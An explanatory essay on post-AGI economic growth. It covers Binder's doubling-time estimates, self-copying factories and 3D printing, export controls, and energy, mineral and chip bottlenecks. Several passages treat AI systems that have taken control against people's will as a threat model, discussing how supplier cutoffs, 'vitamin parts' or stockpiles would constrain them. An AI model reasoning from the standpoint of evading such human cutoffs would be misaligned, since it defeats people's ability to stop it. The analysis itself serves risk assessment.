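The AI systems that control the robots also need computers. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, could do the thinking of about 130 workers. At $70,000 per worker, that is $9.1 million of work a year, so the server would pay for itself in less than three weeks. This payback time is very uncertain because it depends on the computing power of the human brain, for which plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a hundred times more computing than Binder assumes, the payback time would be nearly five years.

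Binder tests a milder version in which both robots and computing cost ten times as much. At emergency level, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Losing two-fifths of the growth rate seems significant, although the economy would still grow extremely fast. The test does not cover Lee's worry that motors would wear out after a week.

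### From 0.85 to 0.32

Binder then adds the main obstacles one at a time. These are his results at emergency level:

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

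For mining and fuel, he doubles the equipment needed to extract a given amount, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels.

Delays slow growth because an unfinished factory ties up steel and machinery that could be used for production. At ordinary growth rates, little output is lost. But an economy that doubles every ten months will double more than twice while materials sit on a building site for two years. In the equation, a delay of τ years multiplies the equipment needed for growth by e^(gτ). If every new machine in the two-industry example took six months to start work, the equation would become g × e^(0.5g) = 0.4. Its solution is about 0.34, so the doubling time would rise from 1.7 years to two.

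Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders install materials gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The growth rate doesn't depend much on the delay for buildings. If the average is two years, the rate is still about 0.48 per year, which means doubling in less than a year and a half, before he accounts for mining becoming more expensive.

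The largest reduction comes from consumption, and it is a matter of choice rather than engineering. Binder uses a standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures how much people prefer having things now to having them later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. When ρ is small, people reinvest a share of about 1/η. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so people might reinvest anywhere from about half to nearly everything. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which lies between his results for emergency level and for plants that never stop.

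Demand for all this output could run out eventually, but probably not at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so much, and others pointed out that governments could also spend without limit on an arms race.

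### How far to trust the figures

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using coarser data. He considers the figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom unreliable. Among the other countries, the rates ran from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States in the middle at 0.54. The result therefore doesn't come from a peculiarity of American accounts.

Forethought's similar answer adds less support than it seems to, because its note credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory check. Binder also lists earlier estimates that reached similar rates, including one by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. All these estimates assume that machines can replace workers everywhere, which is the assumption that matters most.

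Input-output tables have a record of successful forecasts. Binder's article describes how Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was predicting the use of one product in an economy that still worked much as before. Nobody has tested the method on an economy that doubles every year, because no such economy has existed.

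The tables can also hide a shortage, because a single industry in them may include hundreds of products, and one that is very hard to make could delay everything that uses it. A commenter suggested that the most advanced chips might be such a product. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but he admitted that a larger industry could contain a hidden bottleneck.

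### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at these rates only with the right mix of industries, which today's economies lack. In the fastest-growing mix, construction accounts for about 20% of output, compared with 5% in the United States now. Machinery accounts for 17%, compared with 1%. Most American output consists of services and consumer goods, and the buildings and equipment used for services such as hairdressing can't be turned into machine tools.

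Binder first looks at this with a simple calculation. Suppose investors put a fraction f of national output into a fully automated industry every year, and the industry reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at rate g and needs v dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, the time until it matches the whole existing economy is:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

With g at 0.6 and v at 3, investing 13% of output gives a time of 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% gives 12.5 years. Starting with an investment 130 times smaller therefore adds only eight years, because most of the growth comes from compounding.

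Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries and keeps household consumption from falling. Machinery and metals double within months, because so little of today's economy makes them. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. He treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. Without construction delays, utilities double in 2.4 years if plants run at emergency level and in 4.3 years if they run as they do now. In the article, he says electricity would probably take about four years to double and another two to double again. Even with year-long delays and only 30% of output going to investment, the first doubling takes less than seven years.

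The number of robots grows even faster, passing 20 million in about the fourth year at emergency level. In late 2026 there were probably fewer than 100,000 humanoids in the world, so reaching 20 million in four years would mean doubling that number roughly every six months. Shipments grew about that fast in the year to mid-2026, but from a tiny base, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts much slower growth. Binder counts the years only from the arrival of AGI, and he assumes a single planner directs all investment perfectly from the first day. Real investors would back some wrong designs and build some factories in the wrong order. He accepts that an initial learning period could add time, but he also expects industry to have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would save some.

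### Faster methods and accelerating growth

All these figures assume that robots work exactly as American industry did in 2017. Binder thinks better methods could roughly double the growth rate, to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He considers several changes that need no new inventions:

- Workplaces without people don't need offices, canteens, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this saving.
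- AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones.
- Factories could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy will be vastly larger long before it wears out.
- They could return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers per ton of steel than a modern one but tied up less equipment, which would be a good exchange if robot labour were nearly free.

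Binder calculates that the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced expensive workers with machinery. Going back to older production methods would be harder than the calculation suggests, because modern factories make products that didn't exist in 1947, and only 97 of the 398 industries can be usefully compared with any earlier year.

Growth might also speed up as robots get cheaper. Forethought looks at experience curves, which measure how much a product's cost falls as makers produce more of it. Across the economy, production has had to double about three times to halve the cost. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

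That assumption is stronger than it looks, because it implies infinite growth in a finite time. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on. The total time would never exceed six years, so the number of robots would become infinite in the sixth year. Some limit would stop the growth before then. Forethought suggests the limit could be the energy in sunlight, which might support about 100 trillion humanoids. It also warns that one kind of equipment whose production is hard to speed up could slow the growth of all the others.

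Construction delays would probably slow it much earlier. If new capital takes an average of three months to start work, the equation for delays shows that making machines ten times as productive multiplies the growth rate by only about five and a half. With the same delay, doubling every week would need machines hundreds of thousands of times as productive. Forecasts of weekly doublings therefore depend on building things in days. Ordinary factories can't do this, so these forecasts usually involve very small machines. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that energy sets a similar limit, because a solar panel has to generate as much energy as it took to make before it can contribute to growth.

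### Weak links

Binder doesn't try to show that full automation will happen. The person who posted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, and Binder largely agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't arrive, and that they may be right.

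The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the most direct case for slower growth. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. A factory needs all its tasks done, so even if machines do most of them almost for free, output is limited by the tasks that people still do. Automating one more task raises output a little, until the next weak link limits it.

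Binder replies that people could still produce 20 times as much if they had to do only one task in 20. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − p), except that p is now the share of labour that machines take over. Economists who stress weak links see this limit as a cap on output, while Binder stresses that output could grow a great deal before reaching it.

| Share of labour automated | Highest possible output, compared with today | Time to reach it, doubling every 1.2 years |
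|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 years |
| 95% | 20 times | 5.2 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 8.0 years |

The times in the table are lower bounds, because an economy that still depends on human work would grow more slowly than a fully automated one. Rapid partial automation could still cause a short surge in growth, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, reaches the same conclusion. If the automated share rose from 50% to 95% over a decade, the ceiling on output would rise tenfold, which allows growth of about 26% a year.

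Binder's reply fails when displaced workers can't do the remaining work, either because it is too scattered, as Lee argues, or because it needs rare skills. If only 10,000 people could repair a certain machine and training took five years, a million newcomers would not help much during those five years.

It also fails when adding workers doesn't speed up the remaining task. A safety test that takes 30 days still takes 30 days with twice as many inspectors. A delay like this slows growth without capping it, as long as factories can run many tests at once. But if only one facility can run the test, output can't grow past what that facility can handle until someone builds another.

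The reply may also leave engineers too little time. At Binder's rates, they would have about five years to automate the last tasks before output had grown twentyfold. If they took longer, growth would slow to the pace of their progress. If they halved the remaining human share every ten years, for example, the ceiling would double every ten years, and so would the economy, however fast its machines could copy themselves. That would still be faster than most rich countries grow today, but much closer to Lee's picture of the future than to Binder's.

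Also, only some weak links matter for industrial growth. An economy can copy its factories without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because steelworks don't need them. So if AI struggles with some human service, that has little bearing on Binder's forecast. Failures in maintenance, machining or construction would matter much more.

### Slow adoption and regulation

Binder thinks the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay an industrial explosion by only a few years. He compares the arrival of AGI to a wave of skilled workers joining the economy, which businesses can adapt to more easily than a new machine. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

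That comparison works better for office software than for heavy industry, because a business can try a chatbot in an afternoon but has no such quick way to try a steelworks. But the new industry wouldn't have to wait for old firms to reorganise. Investors could build automated factories on empty land, and the simple calculation above shows that a small group of them could start the process. A thousand cautious companies would then slow the process less than one might expect, provided that the eager ones could buy machine tools, power and land.

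A regulation that adds a year to every project makes growth slower but leaves it exponential, and Binder's results for long delays suggest that the loss would be modest. Limiting how many projects can go ahead would restrict growth much more. If a government never approved more than 50 large power plants a year, electricity supply could grow only by a fixed amount each year, and an economy that needed electricity for everything would eventually have to slow down to match. A permit office whose staff grew slowly would have the same effect, even if the government didn't intend it, unless AI systems did the reviewing.

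Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the original version of the interview with Binder, puts the doubling time at about a year even under heavy regulation. It argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that held back would eventually fall behind in military strength as well as wealth. But if the large economies all restricted automated factories and refused to sell the equipment for them, a small country that allowed them would start with far fewer machines. By the simple calculation, starting with a hundredth as many machines would delay it by less than eight years, assuming it could make every part its factories needed from the first day. No small country can do this now, and most would have to import their bearings, chips and machine tools from the economies that had refused to sell them.

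## What 3D printing can and cannot make

A country that couldn't import bearings or machine tools might hope to print them. 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. A conventional factory has to make a mould or set up a series of cutting tools before it can produce a new part, and this usually takes skilled workers. A printer can switch from making brackets to making pump housings within a day if its owner loads a different file. AI systems can already write files, so printing could remove the need for a machinist to turn a design into an object.

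### Three ways to print a part

Most cheap printers melt plastic filament. A motor pushes the filament into a heated nozzle, which moves over a platform and leaves a thin line that hardens as it cools. Resin printers use light to harden a liquid. They produce finer detail, but somebody has to wash each part and cure it under a lamp, and many resins are brittle. The most common metal printers spread a thin layer of powder, melt the required shape with a laser, and repeat. They can make engine parts, so export-control officials worry about them most.

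Whether printing is cheaper than moulding depends mainly on the number of copies. Suppose a company needs a plastic bracket with a volume of 19 millilitres, a little smaller than a matchbox. The open-source RepRap printer built about 19 millilitres an hour (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011, *RepRap*), so it would take an hour to print one bracket. A moulding machine might make one every 30 seconds, but it needs a steel mould first. For illustration, suppose the mould costs $10,000 and takes four weeks to make, and each bracket then costs $0.50 to mould, compared with $3 to print.

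| Brackets | Cost of printing | Cost of moulding | Time on one printer | Time to mould |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | About $10,000 | 1 hour | 4 weeks |
| 100 | $300 | $10,050 | 4 days | 4 weeks |
| 4,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 5.5 months | Just over 4 weeks |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | 11 years | 9 weeks |

Printing and moulding cost the same at 4,000 brackets, when the $2.50 saved on each moulded bracket adds up to the price of the mould. Newer printers are several times faster than RepRap, and a company could run hundreds of them. That would shorten the wait, but each printed bracket would still cost more than a moulded one.

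A printed bracket also has visible ridges and splits most easily between layers, while a moulded one comes out nearly finished and about equally strong in every direction. Jones and colleagues found that large parts printed in one common plastic curled up at the base as they cooled, so the team switched to another plastic that stayed flat.

A steel bracket would also take about an hour to print, since a single laser typically melts a few tens of millilitres of metal an hour, but metal takes more work after printing. Someone has to remove the loose powder, heat the bracket to relieve internal stresses, cut it off its base plate and machine any surface that has to fit another part. Cast metal often needs machining too. Printed metal can be as strong as cast metal, but tiny pores can make it crack sooner under repeated loads, so a buyer who cares about safety will want to test it.

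### The printer that prints some of itself

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project to build a printer that could make another printer. He and his colleagues chose melted plastic partly because a printer that used a laser could not have made its own laser. The first model had a frame of threaded steel rods held together by printed plastic parts. In May 2008, one RepRap finished printing the plastic parts for a second, and people assembled it. The second machine worked as well as the first, and began by printing a belt tensioner for itself in about 20 minutes.

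Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-copying system can make without outside supply. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, gives RepRap's closure as 48% by number of parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73% of all the pieces, and including them lowers closure to 13%. Measuring by volume gives a different figure. A later design called Snappy, which replaces belts and bearings with printed racks and gears, can print 73% of its own volume.

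Sells thought that a redesigned RepRap could soon reach 67%, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic could eventually raise that to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics. The printer needs motors to move and a control chip to follow a file, so a machine that was 94% complete couldn't print anything.

The missing parts also have the longest supply chains. A plastic bracket needs plastic and a printer, while a ball bearing needs hardened steel balls that a factory has ground to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre. According to the RepRap project's website, which gives closure as about 70%, future versions will print their own circuitry but not their chips, with transistors mentioned as a later goal. Alex Ellery is more hopeful in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for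 Discounting in Net Present Value*, where he writes that he thinks printing motors and electronics could lead to a general-purpose factory able to copy itself. Printing a working motor would be progress, but a simple printed circuit is still far from a modern processor.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 2,500 by October 2009, counting related machines that could print RepRap parts but few of their own. This looked like the growth of a self-copying machine, but Jones and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these were copies that other RepRaps had printed. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), written by an early RepRap builder, reports that hardly any owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs much less. A RepRap would take about 58 hours to print the plastic parts for one copy of its second model, while a factory with moulds can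 make the same parts in minutes.

If people had cut AI systems off from suppliers, it wouldn't matter that a factory could make parts more cheaply than a 3D printer, but the systems would still need motors and chips.

### NASA's lunar factory

The same problem appears in a much larger design from 1980, a 100-ton "seed" factory described in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The factory would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. It would produce its own weight in components every working year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same work, call their numbers crude estimates meant to prove the principle.

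The study divides closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has to make every part, generate enough power in the right form, and control the whole process. In 1980 control looked hard enough that the designers considered having people on Earth operate the machines remotely. Capable AI would help most with control. It wouldn't give the factory a way to make a bearing, although it might design a machine that could.

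Claims about self-copying machines can also understate the difficulty, depending on what counts as a "part". The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of such machines, pointed out that copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. In NASA's example, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A fair test has to start from raw materials, or at least from materials that nobody can easily withhold.

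Engineers can look for missing parts by listing everything in the factory and asking which machine makes it. If no machine does, they add one. But the new machine has parts of its own, and some of these may need further machines. Suppose each part on the list adds r new kinds of part on average. The total is then:

total parts = original parts × (1 + r + r² + ...) = original parts / (1 − r)

This works only if r is less than 1, because otherwise the list never ends. The list doubles if r is 0.5 and grows tenfold if r is 0.9. A finite list does exist, because the world's machines, together with their human operators, already make all the world's machines. But NASA says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown." This matters because Forethought and Binder calculate their growth rates by assuming that the whole industrial network copies itself, and a small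 group with a warehouse of printers has no such network. Molecular-scale manufacturing might reduce the minimum size if anyone got it to work.

Earlier studies of space factories, which weren't designed to copy themselves, had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was possible. The other 4 to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. This suits a space agency, because vitamin parts are light and rockets are expensive. For an AI system that people were trying to stop, needing these parts would be a serious weakness, since people could refuse to supply them.

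The system could stockpile vitamin parts, but a growing factory would use them up quickly. If each 100-ton copy needed four tons of them, a 40-ton stockpile would be enough for ten copies. A factory that doubled every year would run out during the fourth year.

Shortages of raw materials can hide in a high percentage too. NASA's team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

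R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory extracts. If an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.05% of the soil, and the factory extracts half of it, R is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.0005), or 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. If the factory processed only 20 kilograms, it would get half of the element it needed. With everything else in full supply, its closure by weight would still be 99.5%, but if every machine needed the element, the factory could build only half as many.

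### Factories without people on the floor

Engineers have wanted self-copying factories for about fifty years. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s of a plant in which ten people would do the work of about 750. Its goals included "self-reproduction". They also describe a system already running at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, in which six computer-controlled machine tools, run by three operators and a supervisor, could make about 500 different parts. The same output would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators.

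In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 staff. It later reported running robot production for up to 30 days with nobody on the floor. In 2024 Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can run around the clock without production workers. Such claims usually cover only the production line, not the people who repair the machines, plan new products and deliver supplies. A phone factory also buys its chips and screens from other companies, so it can be almost fully automatic but have very little closure.

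3D printing has also moved into mass production. In 2025, Apple began selling watches with titanium cases that its suppliers print using lasers. The watches' chips, screens and batteries still come from conventional factories.

Many printers can work overnight without supervision. Companies that run large groups of them have started to automate the removal of finished parts, so that each machine can begin its next job without waiting for a person. Clearing clogged nozzles, dealing with failed prints and finishing parts are harder to automate because they vary more. Better robot control might solve unexpected problems like these, as Cotra and Binder expect. Long experience with unattended factories is therefore good evidence that automating a line doesn't make it self-sufficient, but weaker evidence about what factories could do with AI that handles surprises well.

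### Printing and export controls

Governments limit the spread of weapons partly by controlling who can buy special materials, machines and parts. A supplier that receives a strange order may refuse or report it. A group that could print the part would not have to order it.

Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, made the best-known case that 3D printing could help countries get nuclear weapons. They argued that getting the pieces is one of the hardest tasks in a weapons programme, because attempts to buy or build them raise suspicion. With the right files, they argued, a country could print many specialised components quickly, cheaply and with little technical skill, and hide the work more easily. They accepted that this danger had "not yet fully materialized", and wanted governments to agree on new controls before it did.

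Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, replied that the materials were already controlled. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules, restricted the special steel for uranium centrifuges, including the powdered form that a printer would use. She also disputed that printing removes the need for skill. Printed metal parts need a lot of skilled finishing, and manufacturers had trouble giving printed material the same properties as the conventional kind. A complete nuclear weapon is even harder to make, because no printer can supply nuclear material or high explosives.

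Nelson was more worried about conventional weapons. In 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed took down its files for printable handguns at the US State Department's request, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. A gun is much easier to print than a centrifuge, and someone who prints one can avoid a dealer's checks. She also took printed missile parts seriously, since arms companies were already printing components for guided weapons. She supported controls on metal printers.

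Later assessments mostly agree with Nelson on how urgent the nuclear problem is. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, called the risks "mostly theoretical at this point" and thought that export-control bodies were ahead of the problem, but Marco Fey, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, wanted officials, companies and researchers to treat it more urgently. In 2024 the United States put export controls on some advanced metal printers, much as Nelson had suggested. The history of automated precision machine tools is also somewhat reassuring. They too made sensitive parts easier to produce, but their spread had little visible effect on conflicts between states over nuclear weapons.

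These judgments date from before AI systems could give much expert help. An AI system could adapt a design to whatever printer a group owned, explain why a part had cracked and talk an inexperienced operator through the finishing, so AI most directly weakens the obstacle of expertise. AI helps much less with materials, which a group still has to steal or buy from a supplier who may check its customers. An industrial metal printer often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, comes from a fairly small number of makers and needs regular supplies of powder and gas, so sellers have several opportunities to check a customer. An AI system can also predict whether a part will survive heat, pressure or high speed, but a group that needs to be sure still has to test the part, and a serious test takes equipment, space and time.

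## Whether energy, minerals and chips set the pace

Every robot and factory in the growth forecasts needs materials and power, just as a 3D printer needs powder and electricity as well as a design. People often confuse what limits AI data centres now with what would limit an automated industry many times larger than today's. A shortage that delays a data centre by two years may hardly matter to an industry that grows for twenty years. Oil is plentiful today but could run out after that industry has doubled in size twice.

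### What holds back data centres now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030. Its newer World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, gives 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, so data centres used about 1.5% of it. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%.

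The largest AI sites are growing much faster than that. The IEA tracks 93 of them by satellite. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts (GW) to 17 GW in two years, which means it doubled about every eight months. Once finished, the sites would need about 50 GW, as much as Great Britain. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 0.95 GW. The leading companies have therefore grown rapidly despite shortages, though they would probably have built even faster without them.

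The longest waits are for the grid. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can currently support, and the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it.

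Some American developers want to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that they would have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they use, to keep their computers running when a turbine fails. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports about 180 GW of on-site power planned or under construction in the United States, but the IEA thought that only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas might be powering data centres worldwide by 2030.

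Chips are also in short supply. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, became scarce in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. In its November outlook, the IEA also lists a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Yu (2026) argues in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* that the main problem is now whether electricity arrives on time. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, gives a longer list from an industry forum, including slow construction, immature technology and pressure on funding. A company needs both chips and a grid connection, so it waits for whichever comes last, which can differ by region. The memory shortage suggests that power isn't the only limit everywhere, because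 companies that couldn't get power would have little reason to buy so much memory.

| What a company is waiting for | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Funding | Months, if investors change their minds |
| New chip technology in an existing factory | Many months |
| Enough high-bandwidth memory | Until at least the end of 2027 |
| A solar or wind farm | One to five years |
| A new chip factory | Years |
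| A transmission line | Three to five times as long as a solar or wind farm |

A shortage of electricity restricts AI less than it would restrict a steelworks, because AI systems need less energy for the same task every year. The IEA says the energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that pace, data centres with 17% more electricity than a year earlier could do nearly 12 times as many tasks of the same kind. But users also take up more demanding tasks, such as video generation and work by AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Scarce power therefore mostly limits how many people can use the newest and most demanding systems, and has less effect on abilities that are a year or two old.

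### Growth without fossil fuels

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, for automated factories running day and night, assumes that industry still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also works out what would happen without them. Binder removes every industry's fuel purchases and replaces every three units of fuel with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity demand rises by 42%. He then supplies all the electricity from one technology at a time, at the costs forecast for 2030, and adds power plant parts to what the economy has to make.

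| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Today's fuels, with five times the equipment for oil and gas | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Most of the slowdown with solar power comes from the batteries. Factories could do without them by stopping at night, but then expensive machines would stand idle for half the day. The table also shows that fuel would allow faster growth than solar with batteries even if fuel became much harder to extract, so anyone who cared only about speed would keep burning it.

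Oil would run short first. People have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making today's capital stock of buildings and machines. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, because vehicles and households would keep burning oil in the meantime. In his main text, he writes that growing the capital stock fourfold would largely exhaust the oil, but in an appendix he writes that the oil could support only about a doubling. His numbers fit the appendix better. A fourfold increase means building today's stock three more times, which would take at least 2,100 billion barrels. The remaining oil would run out when the stock reached about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. At one doubling a year, that would take less than two years.

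Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last far longer. Burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder expects a switch to electricity. But that switch is a choice, and AI systems that had taken control against people's will might have little reason to protect the climate. The slower growth rates that come with electricity would then not apply to them.

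If people give up fossil fuels, Binder's headline figure of about one doubling a year looks too fast. There he lowers the growth rate only to 0.70 to account for more expensive mining and fuel, but his detailed calculation for solar gives 0.45 to 0.50. If construction delays reduced the solar rate in about the same way as they reduce his other rates, it would fall to roughly 0.40, and the economy would double every 1.7 years. If people also consumed part of the output, as in his final estimate, doubling would take more than three years.

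The electricity figures also leave out backup power and transmission lines, which developers wait longest for. Automated factories could avoid some of that wait by moving next to their solar farms. Even with generous allowances for all this, the result is very far from today's pace. At 2025's growth rate of 3%, world electricity demand would take about 23 years to double.

### Poorer ores

Metals are less of a problem than oil, because oil is gone once burned, while nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. But miners take the best ore first, so the copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now. When that share halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper.

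Binder estimates that ore would fall to 0.37% copper if the economy doubled from today's size, and a mine would then need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. If the economy grew tenfold, ore would fall to 0.15% copper and a mine would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are held inside other minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

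Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium and iron ores are plentiful, and mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind new equipment and buildings. For these reasons, Binder finds that costlier metal mining alone lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

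In his interview with Forethought, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. The evidence supports him for the metals that industry uses in bulk. It is weaker for metals used in tiny amounts, because one missing ingredient can stop production however little it costs. For example, the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, and one type of equipment for making hydrogen depends on it. Another type works without iridium, but engineers would have to find a substitute for every such metal.

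### Payback times

An industry can grow slowly even when it has all the raw materials it needs. In a later part of his series, Binder calculates a payback time for each sector of the economy. This is how long the sector must run to make as much of its own product as goes into building another sector of the same size. For steel, that amount includes the steel in the new steelworks and the steel its suppliers use to make the rest of the equipment.

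Energy is the easiest case to picture. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that spent all its energy on making more panels could add at most a tenth to its stock of panels each day. Its robots and steelworks might be able to copy themselves faster, but there would be no power to run the extra ones. The same reasoning applies to any product that the whole economy needs:

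growth rate ≤ 1/T

T is the payback time of the sector that makes the product, so the necessary sector with the longest payback time sets the lowest ceiling.

| Sector | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
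| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With solar electricity, the 1.6 years for power limits growth to 0.64 a year, which means the economy would take at least about 1.1 years to double even if nothing else limited growth. Binder's model predicts growth of 0.48 a year, so the limit on electricity explains most of the result.

With today's fuels, the longest payback time in the table would allow a growth rate of about 9 a year, but the economy grows at only 1.15. (This is higher than 0.79 because Binder has removed offices and other things that only human workers need.) The gap arises because each ceiling counts only what a sector needs of its own product, while a steelworks, for example, also needs machine tools, buildings and power. Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, because making machines and steel would then limit growth.

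The ten-day figure for computing measures how much computing it takes to make more computers, which is very little. It leaves out the years companies spend building a chip factory and the time its workers need to learn to run it, so it doesn't conflict with a memory shortage that could outlast 2027. That shortage is the kind of hidden bottleneck that Binder admits his tables could miss.

Better solar technology could greatly shorten the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. Most of the material in today's panels helps them survive for decades outdoors, but in an industry that doubled every few months, a panel would only have to last a year. Binder describes a panel made of thin plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground. With iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to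 build it. After including the energy needed to build the factories and allowing for transport delays, he finds that energy production could double in ten days to a month.

Nobody has built this system. It relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also says that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and could be slower to copy. His calculation is good evidence that physics allows much faster growth than current solar technology does, but weak evidence about how fast a whole economy could double.

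### Rare earths and export controls

Compact electric motors like those in robot joints usually contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Neodymium makes the magnets strong, and a little dysprosium keeps them strong when the motor gets hot. Known reserves of rare-earth ore would last more than 230 years at the 2024 rate of mining. Dysprosium is harder to get, because it makes up a small share of the ore and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar.

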